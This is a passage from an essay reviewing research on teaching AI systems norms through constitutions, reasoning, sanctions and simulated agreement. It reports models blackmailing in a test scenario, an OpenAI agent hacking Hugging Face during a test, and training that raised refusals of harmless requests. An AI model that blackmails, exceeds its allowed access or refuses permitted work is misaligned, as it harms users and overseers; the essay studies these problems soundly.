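Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which a person has the dilemma and the AI gives advice. A user might want help with a reasonable aim that she could achieve more easily by breaking a norm or evading supervision. They produced the conversations in six steps:

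1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. They generated a difficult situation related to a section, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated material.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed the request and improved it.
5. A model answered under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

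This dataset reduced misbehaviour to about 1% with only 3 million tokens (the short pieces a model divides text into), whereas the scenarios modelled on the test had needed about 85 million. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues then left out some steps to find out which mattered. The misbehaviour rate was 2% without the revision of the request, a difference within the margin of error, but 19% without the final rewriting, which is hardly better than with no advice data.

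So nearly all the benefit came from comparing each answer with the text of a principle and revising it. A new nurse might gain as much by writing down what she would do, checking it against the handbook and trying again. But the model trained on the dataset saw only finished answers, which Claude had already checked and revised. What the model learned evidently carried over from advising people to acting by itself. Hills would not expect a pupil to gain that much from correct verdicts alone.

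Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on documents about the constitution. Training on a large set of these documents, together with stories in which an AI behaves admirably, reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not discuss the blackmail test. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less and to answer open questions more in keeping with it, even though the researchers had worried that a model might memorise the text without acting on it. The improvement persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

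Less encouragingly, the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a person can accurately report her clinic's view on confidentiality and give a different one as her own.

Reasons probably don't fully explain these improvements. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests it was partly continuing a familiar kind of story about dangerous machines. Stories about admirable AIs may help by changing how a model predicts an AI character will act, even if it learns no principle from them. Kutasov and colleagues also got a small improvement by adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety training, a change that added no explanation of ethics. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

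### Applying principles that were not in the training

In all these experiments, developers chose the principles before training. The software company that copied a page of the nurses' handbook would like a model that can apply any reasonable page it is given. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train this ability. They contrast their method with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers against a fixed set of principles during training.

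In one study, researchers collected short principles about what people want from language models, such as "generate responses that are friendly". They used 125 for training and reserved others for testing. Each training example came with a random list of eight to fifteen principles, so the model could not succeed by learning one list. The model had to draft an answer, compare it with the listed principles, decide whether to revise it, and write the final version. A larger model, GPT-4.1, supplied the first worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that another model judged to be improvements, and penalised any decline in the quality of the drafts.

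Bell and colleagues trained five models and gave them lists of principles they had never seen. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared their answers with those of the untrained models, which had the same principles in a system prompt. It preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The untrained models did better when also told to criticise and revise their drafts, but they still lost 66.8% to 86.9% of the time.

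The method also helped with professional standards in medicine and finance, which were not part of the training, but the gains were uneven. The judge preferred one trained model's medical answers to those of its untrained version about 90% of the time, while it preferred another's financial answers only 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. Bell and colleagues left out law because they could not establish that the judge was reliable there.

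The researchers hired 162 people to check the judge. A majority of them preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of the comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the judge may be slightly biased in the method's favour. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the others only 52.2% to 73.0% of the time. Even with the principle and both answers in front of them, they often disagreed about which answer followed it better, much as the justices in Tarasoff disagreed about the rule on confidences.

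Part of the trained models' advantage may come from revising more often. They revised over 90% of their drafts, whereas some untrained models seldom revised theirs. When both revised, three of the five trained models kept a clear lead, but for the other two the difference could have been due to chance. The trained models' answers were also about twice as long on average as those of the models told to revise, although the trained models did about as well when Bell and colleagues compared only shorter answers.

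Unlike Ruth, these models received principles without reasons. Their success suggests that applying a principle is partly a general skill, which a learner can acquire from some principles and use on others. But the principles reserved for testing came from the same collections as the training ones, so the models faced only a small change, like Wendy visiting a place similar to home. The method also provides no way to tell a model which principle should prevail, so a hospital that thinks confidentiality matters more than friendliness could only list both. Nor did the models follow every principle they received. When Bell and colleagues gave them a constitution that recommended harm, less than half a per cent of their answers were harmful.

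### Whether the stated principle is the one in use

People can state a rule without following it, or follow one without being able to state it. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, found both problems in language models. In one case, they asked a small model how it handled requests that encourage discrimination, and it said it would not produce stereotypes. But it complied when they asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

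One method prompts a model for a general rule and, separately, for a response to a particular request, and rewards it when the two match. Training can improve the match either by changing the rule to describe the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to follow the rule.

They first tested the method on something they could measure exactly. They trained a model to imitate flips of a hundred imaginary coins, each with its own bias towards heads or tails. The model could produce suitable sequences for a coin but often could not report the bias it was using. They then trained it to make its reports match its own flips, which raised the agreement on coins it had not practised with from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Like Jackson, Pettit and Smith's competent speakers, the model could follow a pattern before it could state it.

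For moral rules, a jury of language models that followed rival ethical theories judged whether each response fitted the stated rule. Pres and colleagues hoped that only vague rules would divide the jury. After they had trained only the rules, they asked another model to write requests that each rule implied the trained model would refuse. The trained model refused 92% of them, compared with 36% before the training. When they trained only the behaviour, the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

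The stated rule may have contributed little to the safer behaviour. Pres and colleagues also trained a model on a judge's general opinion of its responses, without giving the judge a rule. That model's refusals were slightly easier to predict than those of the model trained to follow its own rule. They suggest that holding a model to one stated rule can sometimes be too restrictive.

Without safeguards, the models often became consistent by reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. The report might be true if "safe" means whatever the model does, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. Pres and colleagues avoided this by asking the model to name what it would refuse, what it would provide and on what conditions. They also warn that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. If McDowell is right about virtue, some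 of the best judgement is also hard to put into words, and training a model to act only on what it can state would sacrifice that judgement.

### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from people testing their own methods. Li and colleagues worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Kutasov and colleagues studied Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI measures its models against the Model Spec with a suite of tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) published on the company's alignment blog in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The company reports broad improvement over time, but says that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies. Bell and Pres work at universities, but they also evaluated methods they had invented. Li and colleagues have released their code and data, so others can repeat the work.

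The tests are also narrow. Li and colleagues examined one kind of misconduct and, according to The Decoder, did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their own documents did survive it, but only in a small model and with rewards for harmless behaviour. Rewards for finishing a task by any means might have a different effect. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own. An incident at OpenAI shows why good scores on a few scenarios offer limited reassurance. According to CNA, the company disclosed before its October update that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

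None of the models had argued with anyone about the principles it was learning. They were given reasons written by researchers or other models, just as Ruth was given hers in a sentence from a colleague. Their success therefore suggests that a learner can take in more than a principle's words without joining the deliberation behind it. Taking part might still have taught the models more, but no experiment compared a model that had read the reasons with one that had helped to work them out.

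McDowell's followers can reply that a language model is hardly an outsider to human ethics, because before it sees a spec, it has trained on a vast amount of writing by people who argue about promises, secrets and betrayals. A page of reasons may work only because the model has already learned so much about what people count as a betrayal. Similarly, a short handbook may be enough for a nurse who grew up among people who kept secrets.

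## AI systems that learn norms by taking part or by simulating agreement

A nurse who grew up among people who kept secrets learned most of what she knows about secrecy without a handbook, and she keeps learning that way at work. In the lift on her first day at the clinic, she starts telling her colleagues a funny story about a patient, and they go quiet. She won't do it again, even though the handbook doesn't mention lifts.

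Some researchers think AI systems should learn norms by taking part in a community and noticing what its members approve and disapprove of. Others want an AI system to estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, and to treat written rules as an easier alternative to asking them. With either approach, the system would not need written rules that cover every case.

### Norms that nobody has written down

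In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues describe norms as patterns of behaviour that arise from conventional approval and disapproval, which they call sanctions. Explicit norms are rules put into words, such as laws or the clinic's seven-word rule. Implicit norms can't be stated precisely as a single standard, but people agree about which acts comply with them. They may not know why they comply, or why they mind when others don't. Norms mainly govern dealings with strangers. Friends rely more on their history together, so whoever paid for dinner last time may expect the other to pay this time.

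McDowell also thought that people can agree about cases without a rule they can state. But on his view, a virtuous person sees a reason to act that does not consist in what her colleagues would say if she ignored it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat norms as social technologies that communities happen to develop, not as truths to be discovered. On this account, someone who calls a norm "moral" claims that it is exceptionally important and applies very widely. A nurse who says that gossip is wrong, and not just "not done here", is disapproving more strongly and extending the norm to other hospitals.

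The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should adapt to the changing norms of human groups, and that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. Norms govern almost everything people do at work, and these norms differ between groups and can change quickly. A company that explains its values in training documents, as in model spec midtraining, still can't tell its model what the nurses on a particular ward currently find unacceptable.

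Hadfield therefore wants AI systems to have normative competence. An essay she wrote with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. In the lift, the new nurse has to notice the silence, work out what caused it, and behave differently next time. Working out the cause is the hard part, because her colleagues might have objected to the story, to her loud voice, or to her joking with people she had just met.

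The essay also calls for AI systems that help enforce norms. Enforcing norms is a much larger role than a newcomer's, because a chatbot that stopped responding whenever a nurse gossiped would help decide what the clinic's norms are.

### A newcomer among models that refuse to answer

Hadfield and several colleagues have tested whether language models have this ability. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add a newcomer model to a community of two models that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. The two established models are copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model that does much better when it can see the others' reasoning. The established models follow a norm that nobody tells the newcomer. If the newcomer's latest message complies with the norm, they share their answers and reasoning. If not, it receives only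 the words "No response."

The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms, so that a model could not already know them from its training. Thirty-eight came from a test of how well models follow instructions, and included beginning with "Great question!", using fewer than 30 words and adding a picture of a light bulb. The other ten required invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Each run had 50 questions with three rounds of debate. The newcomer mostly watched the others at first and gradually took part more.

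The newcomer seldom followed the norm even when the researchers gave it a record of the last ten debates, including its own refused messages, and used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Its instructions encouraged it to revive the discussion if the others would not engage, but did not mention that a norm might be the cause. A human newcomer who met with silence would usually suspect she had done something wrong.

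Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a model revises the newcomer's message before it goes out. They compared four designs:

| Module | How it uses earlier debates | How well it followed the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the way the others write, without stating a rule | 61% on average, the best and most consistent |
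| Infer + Edit | States the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit it | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each established model believes and expects | Especially good with symbols |
| Contrastive | Compares the community's messages with the newcomer's refused ones | Learned some norms extremely well and others not at all |

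Asking the two weaker models to state a rule made their results much worse, because a wrong description led to wrong edits. A learner can therefore follow a pattern better than it can describe it, as Pres and colleagues found with coin flips. But Direct Edit has an easy task here, since it only has to make one message look like others.

The difficulty of a norm also depended on what it required. The modules followed norms about 61% of the time when the norm needed one small insertion, but only 17% of the time when it set an exact count. A model might know that it should use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount, so a low score does not always mean that it failed to discover the norm. Some differences are harder to explain. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax".

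### Copying what nobody enforces

In a second experiment, each established model also had habits of its own that didn't affect whether it would share its reasoning. For example, one might write everything in lower case while the other used exclamation marks everywhere. The newcomer had to learn the norm but could ignore these habits.

The modules generally copied both the norm and the irrelevant habits. The better a module followed the norm, the more of the habits it also picked up, and many combinations of module and model copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed stars and the words "side" and "velmish", and it generated an unfounded explanation that lightning bolts were for paragraphs and stars were for secondary points. In another run, the norm was to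 include a star, but the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the important feature.

Copying by Direct Edit is weak evidence that it failed to understand norms, because it was instructed to make the message consistent with how the others communicated. Copying by the Contrastive module is stronger evidence, because it was given a definition of a norm as behaviour that gets people excluded if they omit it, and was instructed to find the smallest rule that explained the refusals. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules copied somewhat less, but they still copied.

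The researchers then gave copying a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established models long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer or listing six dated historical events. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for the answer or the norm. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions once copying had a downside. The models did not become selective in this way. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half with every module.

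Wynn and colleagues conclude that what first looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The distinction is hard to draw in their setting, however, because with only two established models, a shared practice is hard to tell from one model's habit. The surest way to separate a norm from a habit is to send a message without the sonnet and see whether the others still answer, but none of the modules was instructed to try this. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should test whether the community would have refused a message without a particular feature.

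### What arbitrary norms can show about ethical ones

A norm about light bulbs tests whether a model can learn from sanctions at all, because the model couldn't have learned the norm any other way. Real communities also have many arbitrary norms, such as those about dress and greetings, and Hadfield and others argue that enforcing them helps keep a social order stable. A model that can't tell an enforced norm from a colleague's habit would have trouble in any workplace where the difference isn't obvious.

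Ethical norms, though, usually have a purpose that can help a learner work them out. The nurse in the lift knows why patients would mind the story, so she can guess that it caused the silence. Nobody could guess in this way that a community wants a light bulb in every message, so the experiment may underestimate how well a model would learn a norm about secrets from the same number of silences.

In another respect it makes the task too easy. A short program can check whether a message contains a light bulb, but even the nurses may disagree about whether a remark betrayed a confidence. The newcomer also faced one stable norm at a time and never had to choose between two.

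The experiment also can't show whether a model would recognise a norm that it ought to break. The light bulb norm was harmless, and the newcomer got the answers by complying, much as Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change because honesty is good for business. If the nurses on a ward shunned anyone who reported the manager's thefts, a model that learned only from sanctions would learn to keep quiet about them, just as it learned not to gossip.

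### Rules as stored agreements

The other approach starts from contractualism, the family of theories that connect right action with what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should aim at the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. They usually assume the bargain aims at mutual benefit, so their standard differs from Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject. However, they say much of their account would work with his.

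Neither people nor machines can hold such a negotiation before every decision. Levine and colleagues say that people approximate its result with easier methods, chosen according to how much accuracy a case needs, and recommend that AI systems do the same. A method can replace the real discussion with a simulated or remembered one. It can also settle many cases at once by fixing a rule or how much weight each person's welfare should receive.

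| | Deciding one case | Weighting people's welfare | Fixing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people bargain | They negotiate on the spot | A health body decides how to share scarce resources | A legislature debates a law |
| The system simulates a bargain | It models what each person would say | It models how much each person would think a decision valued her | It imagines everybody acting on the rule |
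| The system reuses an old result | It follows a precedent | It applies stored weights | It follows a stored rule |

The clinic's sentence about confidences belongs in the bottom right-hand corner because it gives the result of an old discussion, which people then don't have to repeat. Most of the rules in a model spec belong there too. Levine and colleagues regard fine-tuning on approved answers as a way of supplying precedents, and Feng and colleagues' Case Repositories would do roughly the same thing.

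Levine and colleagues offer one way to make the choice of method precise. Let Δuᵢ(x) be how much person i gains from an arrangement x, compared with having no agreement. The ideal arrangement maximises the product of everybody's gains, a solution to bargaining problems that comes from the mathematician John Nash. Since finding it takes effort, the system should choose the method m that maximises

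> E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, C is what the method costs in computing, storage and asking people, and E means that the system takes an average over what it is unsure of.

Suppose a patient's sister asks a hospital's chatbot how he is. These gains are invented:

| Arrangement | Patient's gain | Sister's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her nothing | 4 | ½ | 4½ | 2 |
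| Tell her only when she can visit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Tell her everything | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Adding the gains favours telling her everything, but multiplying them favours giving the visiting hours, because a small gain for either person lowers the product. Suppose the hospital's stored rule is to tell relatives nothing, and looking it up takes no effort. Simulating a bargain would find the better arrangement with 5 units of effort, and consulting both people would find it with 20. After subtracting effort, the stored rule scores 2, simulation scores 16 − 5 = 11 and consultation scores 16 − 20 = −4, so the chatbot should simulate the bargain.

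This result depends on the units used to measure gains. If the units were twice as large, the numbers for the gains would halve and their products would fall to a quarter. The rule would then score ½ and the simulation 4 − 5 = −1, so the rule would score higher although the case had not changed. Anyone who used the formula would have to decide separately how much computing a given improvement in people's lives is worth. Levine and colleagues present it as one possible formalisation. They also report an experiment in which a simple prompt steered a model between following rules and simulating a bargain, trading effort against accuracy.

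### When people accept cutting a queue

The claim that people reason past their rules rests partly on experiments about an everyday rule against cutting in line. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when breaking it is acceptable. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read short stories set in one of three places: a deli (12 stories), a bathroom queue (7) or airport security (6). In one story, a customer eating soup drops his spoon and needs another.

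The participants judged whether the person could go to the front. They also estimated how long this would delay the queue, how much it would help the person and hurt the others, and what would happen if people were always allowed to cut in for that reason. The last question tests universalization, which means judging an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. Awad and colleagues treat universalization as a rough way to find out whether everyone could agree to the exception.

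*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses the queue study to test language models. It describes a version with 403 participants and a fourth setting, a classroom. The stories varied how long the delay was, how badly off the person would be if she had to wait, and whether cutting in would defeat the purpose of the queue. For instance, someone who queued for an apple and found it rotten has already waited her turn.

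A simple rule against cutting in did not explain how the judgements varied, which fits the idea that people consider what a rule is for. Awad and colleagues offer an example suggesting that the length of the delay can't be the whole explanation either. Getting a glass of tap water takes as long as getting a soda, but it seems fine to go to the front of a deli queue for the water and not for the soda, which is one of the things people are queuing to buy.

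The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that agreement explains the judgements. A participant who has decided that the man may fetch his spoon will probably also think that always allowing it would do no harm, so her second answer may follow from her first. Väyrynen could say that the participants applied their understanding of why people queue, without imagining any bargain. Awad and colleagues present the work as a study of what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

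### Unjust norms and a fixed moral threshold

An AI system that learned norms from American doctors in 1961 would have learned to hide cancer diagnoses from patients. A system that learns from sanctions learns which norms a community enforces, and a majority can enforce norms that harm a minority. Wynn and colleagues add that a model that is good at fitting in might use that skill to deceive or manipulate a group.

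Simulated bargaining offers some protection, because Levine and colleagues count only agreements that people enter without deception or coercion and that leave each of them better off. But they measure "better off" against what each person would have without the agreement. A patient with no other clinic to go to gains from almost any terms, even ones that let the staff gossip about her. Even a perfectly simulated bargain can therefore reproduce an unfair starting point.

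A hybrid design might prevent this by fixing some moral limits and leaving the rest to local learning. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes one with two levels. At the universal level, a language model studies the philosophical literature on ethics, leaving out relativism, and then cases in which a respectable theory goes badly wrong. One such case is killing a person for his organs to save five others, which simple utilitarianism might allow. The model thereby learns a threshold that excludes certain arguments from its deliberation. At the local level, it learns from a community's traditions and choices how much weight to give the remaining considerations.

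Under this scheme, one country may reward achievement at the expense of equality, and people in a dangerous city may give up some privacy for safety. The threshold would rule out a preference for discriminating against a religious minority, or the claim that undocumented immigrants have no right to basic protections, no matter how many local people held such views. This is similar to Beauchamp's view, in which each community specifies a common morality in its own way but may not violate it.

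Nobody has yet built what Yaacov proposes, and he leaves open which texts should define the threshold and whose judgements should guide the local learning. The choice of texts could be contentious. For example, he thinks the threshold should exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though a major ethical theory supports that refusal. Many people would consider the refusal reasonable, and some would consider it the only decent position. A company that adopted a threshold would therefore still have to state some principles and defend them to people who had no part in choosing them. It would need fewer principles than a full constitution contains, and could choose ones that leave less room for reasonable disagreement than Yaacov's example.

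### Whether simulated consent is consent

Habermas wanted an actual discussion because people are poor at imagining what others would say. Better simulation might reduce that problem, but even an accurate prediction that someone would agree is not their agreement. If a nurse correctly predicts that a patient would let her speak to his brother, the patient still hasn't released her from confidentiality, as he would have by telling her she could. He can reasonably be angry that she didn't ask.

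People act on presumed consent in small matters. Awad and colleagues suggest that it may be fine to take some coffee from a colleague's desk if you know he would agree, since he will probably want some of yours later. Few people would borrow his car on the same reasoning. The difference seems to depend on how much is at stake, how easy it is to ask him, and whether the decision is his to make, regardless of what he would choose.

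Levine and colleagues can accept much of this. They offer simulation as a substitute for agreement, and they think real bargaining becomes crucial in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite settlement. But their formula treats asking people as a drawback, and it counts being asked as a benefit only if somebody includes it in the gains. The system also chooses the method itself, and if it wrongly decides not to ask, someone else bears the consequences. A hospital could deal with this by listing the decisions for which its chatbot must always ask, such as passing on a diagnosis, but that list would be another set of written rules.

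### Finding out why a system decided as it did

A patient who thinks a nurse has broken a handbook rule can cite the rule, but he may have nothing to cite against a chatbot that learned its norms from what colleagues let pass without objecting, or derived them by simulating a bargain. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, notes this problem for systems that learn values from examples, since people who can't identify the grounds for a verdict are badly placed to contest it. An auditor has a similar difficulty, because she may learn little from the system's past good decisions about how it will handle a case with different facts.

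Some designs leave more to inspect than others. Three of Wynn and colleagues' modules produced a written statement of the norm they had inferred, which is how the researchers discovered the stars and the "velmish". Direct Edit, the module that followed norms best on average, produced no written statement. A simulated bargain could include a record of what the system assumed about each person, and the patient could then object that the assumptions about him were wrong.

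Yaacov suggests that a slow system that reasons in ordinary language could train a faster one for urgent decisions and later reconstruct the reasons for what the fast one did. The reconstructed reasons might justify a decision well without having caused it. An auditor would want to compare those reasons with the fast system's decisions in many cases, including some in which the stated reason implies a different verdict.

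### Whether to teach moral values first

Sharadin doubts that AI systems should learn morality before other values, as a threshold requires. He argues that developers who aim first at moral values, and only later, if at all, at humour, prudence, taste or truth, rely on three assumptions.

The first argument is that morality is more important than other values. Sharadin replies that moral considerations don't always win, since a slightly disrespectful act may be right if it greatly improves someone's life. Moral failures aren't always the most dangerous either, because a machine that is indifferent to whether its beliefs are true could do enormous harm. Saying that moral values matter more when other things are equal doesn't help, because other things are seldom equal.

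The second assumption is that methods for teaching moral values will also work for other values. But sensitivity to different values may require different abilities, just as a thermometer can't measure air pressure even though temperature and pressure are related. Written descriptions may be enough to teach a model about promises, but the value of a piece of music may be hard to appreciate without hearing it.

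The third is that values mostly interact by outweighing one another, so that a system could learn each kind separately and then learn to weigh them. Sharadin objects that values also strengthen, weaken and disable each other, as Dancy says reasons do. A cruel joke may be funnier because its target is a terrible person, and less funny if everybody loves him. If values interact in these ways, a system that studied morality alone would get even morality wrong. Sharadin argues that this form of holism is a serious enough possibility that developers would be taking a risk by ignoring it, though he doesn't try to prove it.

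He would have systems learn about all kinds of value together, or at least those that interact most, such as morality and prudence. He admits this is much harder, since even a good set of moral examples is difficult to collect. Language models may already come closer to this kind of learning than his argument suggests, because they learn from text about jokes, money and music as well as duty before anyone trains them on a constitution. His objection applies more clearly to the later stages of training, if developers reward and test moral conduct in isolation.

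It also allows a modest threshold. How funny a joke is may affect whether it is unkind to tell it at a patient's leaving party, but it is hard to think of a joke funny enough to justify denying a minority medical care. A threshold that covers only cases like the second can be set without a complete account of how values interact.

Everything above the threshold would still require decisions about how values trade off. Sharadin thinks developers can't stay neutral about these decisions, because a system could know that a remark is funny, hurtful and politically useful without knowing whether to make it. They must either decide for their users and explain how, or let users choose. Letting users choose works for choices that mainly affect themselves. But if a user tells ChatGPT to value a good joke above discretion and then asks for a birthday invitation, she is also choosing for her friend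 Leo, who has just stopped drinking.
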